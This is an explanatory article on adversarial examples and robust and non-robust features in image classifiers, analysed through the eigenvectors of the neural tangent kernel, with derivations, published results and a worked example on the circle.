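# Robust and non-robust features in the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

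## What are adversarial examples, robust features and the tangent kernel?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The classifier labels the original correctly, and a person usually sees no difference between the two. Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon in neural networks in 2014, and researchers have disagreed since about its cause. On one influential account, images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse, and networks learn these patterns because they lower the training loss. The neural tangent kernel describes the training of very wide networks in closed form, which lets researchers write such patterns as explicit functions and test each one separately.

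### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

An attack needs a limit on how far it may move the input, since otherwise it could replace the picture with one of something else. This limit, the budget, consists of a number ε and a way of measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation δ is its largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may move by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary ℓ∞ budgets as 0.3 for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The CIFAR-10 leaderboards that *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on still use 8/255 for ℓ∞,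 and they use 0.5 for ℓ2.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write L for the classifier's loss on an image x with true label y, and ∇ₓL for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attacked image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε could raise it more. Such small changes matter because their effects add up. A linear score wᵀx can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmd for d pixels with an average absolute weight of m, so the shift grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25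 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear, so a single step can miss the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one moves the image back inside the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π stands for that projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, yet the final losses were nearly equal, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

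Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, because the attack may miss perturbations that would cause an error. This bound can be far above the true value when the model's input gradients vanish or are misleading, which is called gradient masking. Evaluators therefore tend to report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

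The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the network's parameters, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. Training alternates between perturbing a batch of images so as to raise the current network's loss and updating θ to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reached robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure has since risen, though slowly: of the ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated at 8/255, the weakest has a robust accuracy of 43.21% and the strongest 70.69%.

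### Predictive patterns that a small change reverses

Goodfellow's linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why trained networks rely on directions that are so easy to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this reliance to the data. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use any signal that predicts the label, including signals that people cannot see. Some of these signals are brittle, and an attacker can reverse them to change the prediction without changing the visible content.

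A toy problem in the lecture notes of Cagnetta and colleagues has the same structure. The label y is +1 or −1. One coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is Gaussian noise of variance 1 around a mean of 10y/√d, which is only 0.1y for d = 10,000. Each of these weak coordinates alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 20/√d, or 0.2, can shift all the weak means to the wrong side of zero, which makes the average almost always wrong. The strong coordinate keeps its sign because it is at distance 1 from zero. A classifier therefore has to use the brittle coordinates to raise its accuracy from 90% to 99%.

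Whether real photographs contain anything similar is an empirical matter, and Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments on it.

In the wrong-label experiment, they took each training image, chose a target class t, and used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network classified it as t. The ℓ2 limit on the perturbation was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal classes. They then labelled the perturbed image t. To a human, almost every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. A picture of a frog, for example, might be labelled "truck" because of a perturbation too small to see. They trained new networks on this data and tested them on the original test images with the correct labels. With targets chosen at random, the new networks reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6%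 for networks trained on the original data.

With random targets, PGD might add a faint trace of the visible, robust features of class t, and the new network might learn from that trace. Gabriel Goh measured such leakage and found it small. A second version of the experiment addresses this concern more directly. The target was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned only the visible content of the training images would have misclassified the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, which is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are mere noise.

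The result may also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the wrong-label data made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this data, as one would expect if all of them pick up similar brittle signals.

The other experiment instead tries to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and recorded its penultimate-layer activations g(x) for each training image x. They then started from a different, randomly drawn training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations matched g(x). They gave the resulting image the label of x. It should contain the features that the robust network uses, while everything else in it comes from an image whose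 class is unrelated to the label. They trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the construction with the activations of an ordinary network. All four networks below were tested on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
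| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control row is the most important because the same procedure produced no robustness there. The robustness must therefore come from the features of the adversarially trained network, not from the image-blending. Even so, the robustified data gave less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training achieves at the larger budget. These figures also come from PGD and similar gradient attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later re-examined robustified data with AutoAttack because PGD may overstate robustness.

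Ilyas and colleagues support their experiments with a small solvable model. Two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The inverse gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little, so a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm in those directions changes the output a lot. In this model, non-robust features are a mismatch between the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker and the distance defined by the data's covariance. Adversarial training blends Σ with the identity matrix, which reduces the heavy weights.

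The evidence supports the claim that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs" that do not rely on such features. The terms are still in use, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies them to medical scans.

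### Two definitions of useful and robust

Up to this point "feature" has meant something like "pattern". Formally, a feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one over the data, and then define, for labels y = ±1:

- f is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that its output correlates with the label;
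- f is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that the correlation survives the worst perturbation of each input.

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, who brought these ideas to the tangent kernel, replace correlation with accuracy. They use the feature itself as a classifier, with the sign of its output as the predicted label:

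- its usefulness ρ is the probability that sign f(x) = y;
- its robustness γ is the probability that sign f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ, which is the feature's robust accuracy.

They call a feature useful if ρ exceeds the frequency of the most common label, and useful but non-robust if γ is also zero or very close to zero.

They say they made the change because accuracy extends naturally to several classes, where the feature returns one number per class and predicts the class with the largest. With two classes, only the sign of the output counts, so features of very different magnitude need no rescaling, but the position of zero now matters. A feature that separates the classes well but whose outputs are all positive is useless as a classifier under the accuracy definition. The centring step of Ilyas and colleagues would have avoided this problem.

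Tsilivis and Kempe also set a lower threshold for "robust" than Ilyas and colleagues. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is bounded away from zero, meaning that an adversary cannot make it wrong everywhere. Suppose a feature outputs +1 and −1 equally often and has 90% accuracy and 30% robust accuracy. The correlation for such a feature equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it is 0.8 without an attack and −0.4 under attack. Ilyas and colleagues would class the feature as non-robust. For Tsilivis and Kempe it is 0.3-robust, even though it does worse under attack than a coin toss. The value of γ is therefore more informative than the label "robust". The accuracy-based definitions apply from here on.

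### From a wide network to a fixed kernel

Ilyas and colleagues studied non-robust features only indirectly in their experiments, by manipulating training data. Writing down a feature requires a formula for the trained classifier, and such a formula exists for very wide networks.

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with a single output, and let θ₀ be its parameters before training. As long as training moves the parameters only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

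f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇θf(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇θf(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters, a very long vector that depends on x. This linearised network is linear in θ but still a complicated function of the image. The tangent kernel, often abbreviated NTK, is the inner product of two such gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇θf(x)ᵀ ∇θf(x′).

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are for the purposes of training. If Θ(x, x′) is large, a parameter update that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

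The kernel appears as soon as one asks how predictions change during training. Take n training images xⱼ with labels yⱼ = ±1, the squared loss ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², and gradient descent with learning rate η in such small steps that time t is effectively continuous. The parameters then move at the rate −η Σⱼ ∇θf(xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate of ∇θf(x)ᵀ times that movement, which is

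df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ).

Each training image thus changes the prediction at x in proportion to its own remaining error and its kernel similarity with x. The equation holds for any network, wide or narrow, but Θ depends on the current parameters and normally changes as they are updated.

The tangent kernel stops changing during training in the limit of infinite width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove this for the squared loss, provided that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive and the learning rate η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. With high probability over the random starting weights, the kernel then changes during training by at most the order of 1/√width, and the network's output stays equally close to that of its linearisation. Each weight moves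 by a vanishing amount, but together these movements produce a finite change in the output. In their experiments, a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, followed its linearisation closely, although the discrepancy grew with the size of the training set.

This is the fixed-kernel regime, or lazy regime. Making a network very wide is one way to reach it. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that multiplying the output by a suitable scale factor also puts almost any parametric model there, if its output starts near zero. Networks of moderate width with large learning rates, which are common in practice, generally leave the regime. One can still compute their kernel at the current weights, called the empirical tangent kernel, but it changes during training.

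### The closed-form predictor and the Gram matrix

With Θ fixed, the equation for df/dt is linear and has an exact solution. Write X for the training images, Y for the vector of their labels, Θ(x, X) for the row of n kernel values between a new input x and the training images, and Θ(X, X) for the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of training images, the Gram matrix. If the network's output is zero before training, the prediction at time t is

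fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y,

where I is the identity matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. As t grows the exponential dies away, and at convergence

f∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

The sign of f∞(x) gives the predicted class. This is kernel regression, which predates deep learning. The formula contains no trained weights because the architecture fixes Θ and the training set supplies everything else except the input x.

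The zero starting output is a convenience. A real network begins with some random function f₀, and Lee and colleagues give the term that this adds to the prediction,

f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) f₀(X).

Building the network as the difference of two identical copies removes its initial output f₀, because the copies cancel before training. Tsilivis and Kempe instead read the closed form as an average over random initializations, and they often subtract f₀ before comparing a real network with the kernel.

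f∞ reproduces the labels of the training images exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all functions in the kernel's function space that do so. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that, in a regression setting, this minimum-norm fit is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, whereas stopping training early can achieve the best possible rate of robust error for target functions of a given smoothness. Adversarial vulnerability therefore persists at infinite width, and the closed form is a reasonable place to look for its source.

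Everything in the formula that depends on the training set as a whole passes through the Gram matrix, and its eigenvectors are the natural way to take it apart. Multiply the matrix by a list of n numbers, one for each training image, and the result is usually a quite different list. An eigenvector vᵢ is a list that the matrix only stretches,

Θ(X, X) vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ,

and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the factor by which it does so. Because the Gram matrix is symmetric, one can choose n eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, and these suffice to build any labelling of the training set: Y = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀY) vᵢ. The convention is to number them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

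Each eigenvector can be read as a set of scores, one for each training image. Suppose there are only two images, each with kernel value 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, so the network's gradients for them are very similar. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, 1.9, is proportional to (1, 1) and gives both images the same score. The other has eigenvalue 0.1, is proportional to (1, −1), and gives them opposite scores.

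## How does the kernel split a prediction into features?

The closed form gives the trained network's prediction as a function of the image. This function can be written as a sum of n simpler functions, one for each eigenvector of the Gram matrix. Tsilivis and Kempe treat these functions as the network's features.

### From eigenvectors to functions

The eigenvectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the Gram matrix equals a weighted sum of n simple matrices:

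Θ(X, X) = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Multiplying a list of n numbers by vᵢvᵢᵀ keeps the part of the list that lies along vᵢ and deletes the rest. The inverse has to undo the stretching, so it has the same eigenvectors with 1/λᵢ in place of λᵢ:

Θ(X, X)⁻¹ = Σᵢ λᵢ⁻¹ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

This requires every eigenvalue to be positive, which the convergence results for wide networks assume anyway. Substituting the sum into f∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y gives

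f∞(x) = Σᵢ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀY.

The function f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th kernel feature. The split is exact and works for any kernel regression with an invertible Gram matrix. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023), for instance, applies it to a form of robust training whose Gram matrix also has rows for the network's input derivatives, and calls the resulting functions "eigenfeatures".

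Two products make up the formula. The first, vᵢᵀY, measures how well the labels line up with the scores in the i-th eigenvector, and is the same for every image. The second, Θ(x, X)vᵢ, depends on the image x because it sums the scores of all the training images, each weighted by its kernel similarity to x.

On a training image the formula becomes simpler. The row Θ(xⱼ, X) is the j-th row of the Gram matrix, so Θ(xⱼ, X)vᵢ is the j-th entry of Θ(X, X)vᵢ, which equals λᵢvᵢ. The eigenvalue cancels:

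f⁽ⁱ⁾(xⱼ) = (vᵢᵀY)(vᵢ)ⱼ.

On the training images, a kernel feature therefore equals its eigenvector's scores times a constant, and it extends those scores to new images. Its squared values on the training set add up to (vᵢᵀY)². Because every label is +1 or −1, these sums add up to n over all the features, so (vᵢᵀY)²/n is the share of the labels that feature i accounts for.

The eigenvalue does matter away from the training set. Take again the two images with kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and label them +1 and −1. The first eigenvector gives both images the same score, so v₁ᵀY = 0 and the first feature is zero everywhere. The second feature makes the whole prediction:

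f⁽²⁾(x) = 10 (Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂)).

Even at x₁, the two kernel values differ by only 0.1, and the factor 1/λ₂ = 10 scales this difference up to the required output of 1. If both images had the label +1, the prediction would come entirely from the first feature, whose factor is only 1/1.9.

In a fully trained kernel predictor, the size of a feature on the training images depends only on vᵢᵀY, so a feature with a tiny eigenvalue can account for a large share of the labels. Tsilivis and Kempe's statement that each eigenvalue weights the importance of its feature in the final prediction is therefore misleading for such a predictor, at least on the training images.

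### What the labels and the scale change

Each kernel feature is a number, vᵢᵀY, times a function that does not involve the labels:

gᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ.

Several papers use gᵢ itself but scale it differently. *Toward Large Kernel Models* (2023) divides by √λᵢ instead of λᵢ, so that the function has norm one in the kernel's function space. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, does not divide at all. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, restate Tsilivis and Kempe's formula but use the word "feature" only for the eigenfunction without the label factor. This distinction matters because the label factor determines whether a feature appears in the prediction and with which sign.

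Relabelling a set of photographs from "car or aeroplane" to "mostly blue or not" changes the numbers vᵢᵀY but not the eigenvectors, the eigenvalues or the functions gᵢ, which depend only on the architecture and the images. A feature that accounted for much of the old labelling may vanish under the new one, and the accuracy of every other feature changes. Whether a kernel feature is useful or robust therefore depends on the task as well as the function.

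The label factor also points the feature in the right direction. If vᵢ is an eigenvector then so is −vᵢ, and software may return either. The choice would turn gᵢ from a good classifier into a bad one, but it has no effect on f⁽ⁱ⁾, in which vᵢ appears twice. Moreover,

Σⱼ yⱼ f⁽ⁱ⁾(xⱼ) = (vᵢᵀY)² ≥ 0,

so a kernel feature never correlates negatively with the training labels. Its accuracy can still be below one half, even on the training set, because accuracy counts only signs. A feature can be right by a wide margin on a few images and narrowly wrong on many.

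Multiplying a feature by a positive constant therefore does not change its accuracy or robust accuracy, but it multiplies the feature's contribution to the sum by the same constant. Two features with the same accuracy and robust accuracy can contribute very different amounts to f∞, and a plot of usefulness against robustness does not show this difference.

With more than two classes, Y is a table with one column per class, and vᵢᵀY is a fixed list of numbers, one per class. If all outputs share one kernel, as in the formula of Tsilivis and Kempe, the feature's output is this list multiplied by gᵢ(x). The predicted class is the one with the largest number in the list if gᵢ(x) is positive and the smallest if it is negative, so a single kernel feature can predict only two of the classes. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, while guessing gives 10%. Low scores for single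 features on such a task are therefore weak evidence of how well the features work together.

### When eigenvalues coincide

If two eigenvalues are equal, the Gram matrix scales every combination of their eigenvectors by the same factor, so every combination is also an eigenvector. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span can therefore serve as the eigenvectors, and the individual features depend on this arbitrary choice. Suppose the labels have components 3 and 4 along one pair of eigenvectors. If we rotate the pair until one vector points along the labels' projection onto the plane, the components become 5 and 0. One feature then makes the pair's entire contribution to the prediction, and the other is zero.

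Only the sum of the two features is well defined, because it does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors. It equals λ⁻¹Θ(x, X)PY, where λ is the shared eigenvalue and P projects onto the plane the eigenvectors span. Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito (2010), in *On Learning with Integral Operators*, accordingly write the eigendecomposition with one projection for each distinct eigenvalue rather than one for each eigenvector.

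Eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal in real data, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. Rosasco and colleagues quote a bound on how far the space of the leading eigenvectors can turn when the matrix changes slightly. If g is the gap to the next eigenvalue and the change is no larger than g/4, the space turns by at most 2/g times the size of the change. When g is very small, the bound guarantees almost nothing. For example, two nearly unrelated images might each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.001 with each other. The eigenvectors are then proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the labels (+1, −1) fall entirely on the second. Raising the first image's kernel value with itself from 1 to 1.01 turns both eigenvectors by about 39 degrees. The labels now split roughly 40 to 60 between the two features, although the full prediction hardly changes.

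Where eigenvalues are close together, it is therefore safer to examine neighbouring features as a block. Lin does this for a small network that had learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that the trained network uses sines and cosines of its inputs. Lin measured the overlap between the space spanned by the leading 56 eigenvectors of the network's empirical tangent kernel and the 28-dimensional space of sines and cosines of the first number. The overlap was 27.54 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.83 for random vectors.

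### Splitting the loss gradient

When the prediction splits into features, so does the loss gradient that FGSM and PGD use. The kernel predictor comes from training with the squared loss, but Tsilivis and Kempe attack it with the cross-entropy loss. They pass the output through the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and treat the result as the probability that the label is +1. The squared loss would be a poor choice for attacking training images, because f∞(x) = y on those images and the loss gradient, (f∞(x) − y)∇ₓf∞(x), is therefore zero.

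Let ŷ = (y + 1)/2, which is 1 or 0. For any function f, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL(f(x), y) = (σ(f(x)) − ŷ) ∇ₓf(x).

For the full predictor, ∇ₓf∞ is the sum of the feature gradients ∇ₓf⁽ⁱ⁾. The same formula applied to one feature gives ∇ₓf⁽ⁱ⁾ as the feature's own loss gradient divided by σ(f⁽ⁱ⁾(x)) − ŷ. This divisor is never zero, since the sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1. Substituting yields Proposition 1 of Tsilivis and Kempe:

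∇ₓL(f∞(x), y) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓL(f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), y), with αᵢ = (σ(f∞(x)) − ŷ) / (σ(f⁽ⁱ⁾(x)) − ŷ).

The coefficient has a simpler form that covers both labels:

αᵢ = (1 + exp(y f⁽ⁱ⁾(x))) / (1 + exp(y f∞(x))).

The value of αᵢ is always positive. On a training image, where y f∞(x) = 1, a feature whose output is zero has αᵢ = 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54, and a feature that produces the correct output of 1 by itself has αᵢ = 1.

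The coefficient αᵢ only corrects for the difference between the loss's slope at f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) and its slope at f∞(x). It does not measure how important feature i is to the attack. After this correction, every term in the sum is ∇ₓf⁽ⁱ⁾(x) multiplied by the same number, σ(f∞(x)) − ŷ. How much a feature contributes to the gradient therefore depends on how steeply its own output changes with the pixels.

Tsilivis and Kempe present the result as a way to divide an adversarial perturbation into robust and non-robust parts. For a one-step attack with an ℓ2 budget, the division is exact because the perturbation is a multiple of the gradient. FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the sign of a sum is not generally the sum of the signs, so for FGSM the proposition divides the gradient but not the perturbation. For example, if three features contribute 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2 at some pixel, the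 total is 0.1 and FGSM raises the pixel, although two of the three contributions are negative.

### Kernel features and neuron activations

Most research on robust features uses "feature" to mean the activation of a neuron, usually in the penultimate layer. For example, in *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) write a trained network as βᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and β holds the output weights. Their features are φ and its projections onto chosen directions in activation space.

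Unlike activations, which depend on a network's weights and change during training, the kernel features of an infinitely wide network come from a closed form and need no trained weights. There is one kernel feature per training image, while the number of activations equals the width of the layer. Each kernel feature is already a classifier with its own accuracy, whereas an activation needs output weights before it can predict anything.

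Kernel features correspond to directions in the last layer in one special case, when only the output weights β are trained. The gradient of the output with respect to β is φ(x), so the tangent kernel reduces to φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Apart from a factor of n, its Gram matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix that Singh and colleagues analyse, the average of φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ over the n training images. Let uᵢ be an eigenvector of that average. If the network fits the labels exactly, the corresponding kernel feature is (βᵀuᵢ)(uᵢᵀφ(x)), the part of the output that comes from the component of φ(x) along uᵢ. The full tangent kernel also includes the gradients of all the earlier layers, so its features generally differ from directions in the last layer.

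In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, Lin found that the leading eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel matched grammatical properties of the text, such as parts of speech, better than the principal components of the model's activations did at the same budget. This is evidence about one trained model outside the fixed-kernel regime, and it concerns interpretability, not robustness. Kernel features have no location in the network, so researchers cannot switch one off by editing a neuron. Lin partly gets around this limitation by restricting the kernel to the parameters of one layer at a time.

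### A worked example on the circle

When the inputs lie on a circle, we can work out every kernel feature by hand. Let each input be a point at angle θ, drawn uniformly, with label y = sign(cos θ), so the right half of the circle is +1 and the left half is −1. Assume the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning its value for two points depends only on the angle between them. The attacker may shift a point by up to ε degrees in either direction, and the point keeps its original label.

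For evenly spaced training points, each row of the Gram matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, note that the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sampled sines and cosines. Every frequency k above zero has two of them, sin kθ and cos kθ, with the same eigenvalue. This is a case of coinciding eigenvalues, so the well-defined feature is the joint contribution Fₖ of the pair. The labels are symmetric about θ = 0 and have no sine component, which leaves a multiple of cos kθ. With many training points the multiples approach the Fourier coefficients of the label function:

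sign(cos θ) = (4/π)(cos θ − ⅓ cos 3θ + ⅕ cos 5θ − …).

Each term is one feature. The features with even k are zero, however large their eigenvalues, because the labels are orthogonal to them.

To find the accuracy of Fₖ for odd k, divide the circle at the points where cos kθ = 0. This gives 2k arcs, each 180/k degrees wide, on which Fₖ is alternately positive and negative. Each half of the circle contains k whole arcs. The two outermost arcs of each half have the correct sign (for k = 1 they are the same arc), so (k+1)/2 of its arcs are correct and (k−1)/2 are wrong. Over the whole circle k + 1 of the 2k arcs are correct, and the accuracy is

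(k + 1)/(2k).

An attacker can change the prediction at any point that lies within ε degrees of the end of a correct arc. This removes ε degrees from both ends, so the robust accuracy is

(k + 1)(180/k − 2ε)/360 while ε < 90/k, and zero from there on.

The table gives the results for ε = 10 degrees. Its eigenvalues come from Basri and colleagues' formula for a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms. They are proportional to 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1 and to 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3.

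| Frequency k | Eigenvalue relative to k = 1 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| 7 | 0.009 | 57.1% | 12.7% |
| 9 | 0.006 | 55.6% | 0% |

The feature with k = 9 is strictly a useful, non-robust feature, because it is more accurate than guessing but a shift of 10 degrees can make it wrong at every point. No classifier can do better here than the 88.9% for k = 1, because two points on opposite sides of the true boundary and less than 20 degrees apart can both move to the angle halfway between them, where a classifier can give only one answer.

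The full predictor, however, is also 88.9% robust. Its features add up to the label function, which changes sign only at the true boundary. The non-robust features do no harm in this sum because they are small. F₁ has amplitude 4/π and F₉ only a ninth of that, and adding F₉ to F₁ does not change any prediction. Adding 10F₉ instead would change some. At θ = 60°, F₁ + 10F₉ is (4/π)(0.5 − 1.11), which is negative although the label is +1. Yet F₉ and 10F₉ have the same accuracy on their own, 55.6%. Finding useful, non-robust features in a predictor is therefore not enough to show that they make it vulnerable. One also has to know their weight in the sum and whether the robust features outweigh them.

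The example also depends on the bias terms. Without them, a hidden unit in a two-layer ReLU network computes max(wᵀx, 0), which equals half of wᵀx plus half of |wᵀx|. On the circle, the first part is a wave of frequency 1, and the second repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units can therefore produce cos 3θ or any higher odd frequency. Basri and colleagues prove that the corresponding eigenvalues of the bias-free kernel are zero in the limit of infinitely many training points.

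For a finite training set, the Gram matrix still has eigenvectors that look like cos 3θ at the training points, with very small eigenvalues, but the functions that extend these eigenvectors look quite different between the points. Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points from cos 3θ. The network matched every point by combining even frequencies, but it oscillated wildly in between. If the 51 points are evenly spaced, cos 48θ agrees with cos 3θ at all of them. An eigenvector's scores on the training set are therefore not enough to predict how its feature behaves a short distance away, where an attacker searches for adversarial examples.

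## Which features of image classifiers are robust?

On the circle, robust accuracy fell as the eigenvalue fell. In real images, Tsilivis and Kempe found that the most robust features tend to have large eigenvalues, and that many other features predict the label but fail under a small perturbation.

### Testing one feature at a time

Tsilivis and Kempe used two tasks: recognising the ten MNIST digits, and telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. For both tasks, they computed the tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. These kernels have closed-form expressions, which the Neural Tangents software library evaluates, so they didn't need to train any networks for this experiment.

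They estimated each kernel feature's usefulness by using it alone to classify held-out images and measuring its accuracy. To estimate its robustness, they attacked the same images with FGSM, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and measured the accuracy again. The attack follows the gradient of the single feature, not that of the full predictor, so low accuracy under attack means that an attacker who targets this feature can reverse its predictions. An attack on the full predictor might leave the same feature's predictions unchanged.

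Tsilivis and Kempe write in the main text that the Gram matrix for MNIST covers the whole training set of 50,000 images, but in the appendix they write that they used a subset of 10,000. The smaller number probably applies to the published MNIST plots, which are in the appendix.

### Accuracy plotted against robustness

Scatter plots show the first 100 features of each kernel, with robust accuracy on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and colour indicating each feature's position in the eigenvalue order. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst perturbation, so it cannot exceed accuracy without one. Useful features that are not robust appear at the upper left.

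Many features classify cars and aeroplanes better than chance but have a robust accuracy near zero. Most features with high robust accuracy are among those with the largest eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe report both patterns for both datasets, and the plots for a given dataset change little between architectures.

Features are robust here only in a relative sense, and no single feature comes close to being a good robust classifier. The CIFAR-10 plots extend to an accuracy of about 80% and a robust accuracy of about 60%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

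A high robust accuracy can also be trivial. Suppose that all kernel values are positive, as they are for a fully connected ReLU network when the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and nobody has subtracted the mean image. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the entries of the first eigenvector then all have the same sign. The first feature,

f⁽¹⁾(x) = λ₁⁻¹ (v₁ᵀY) Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)(v₁)ⱼ,

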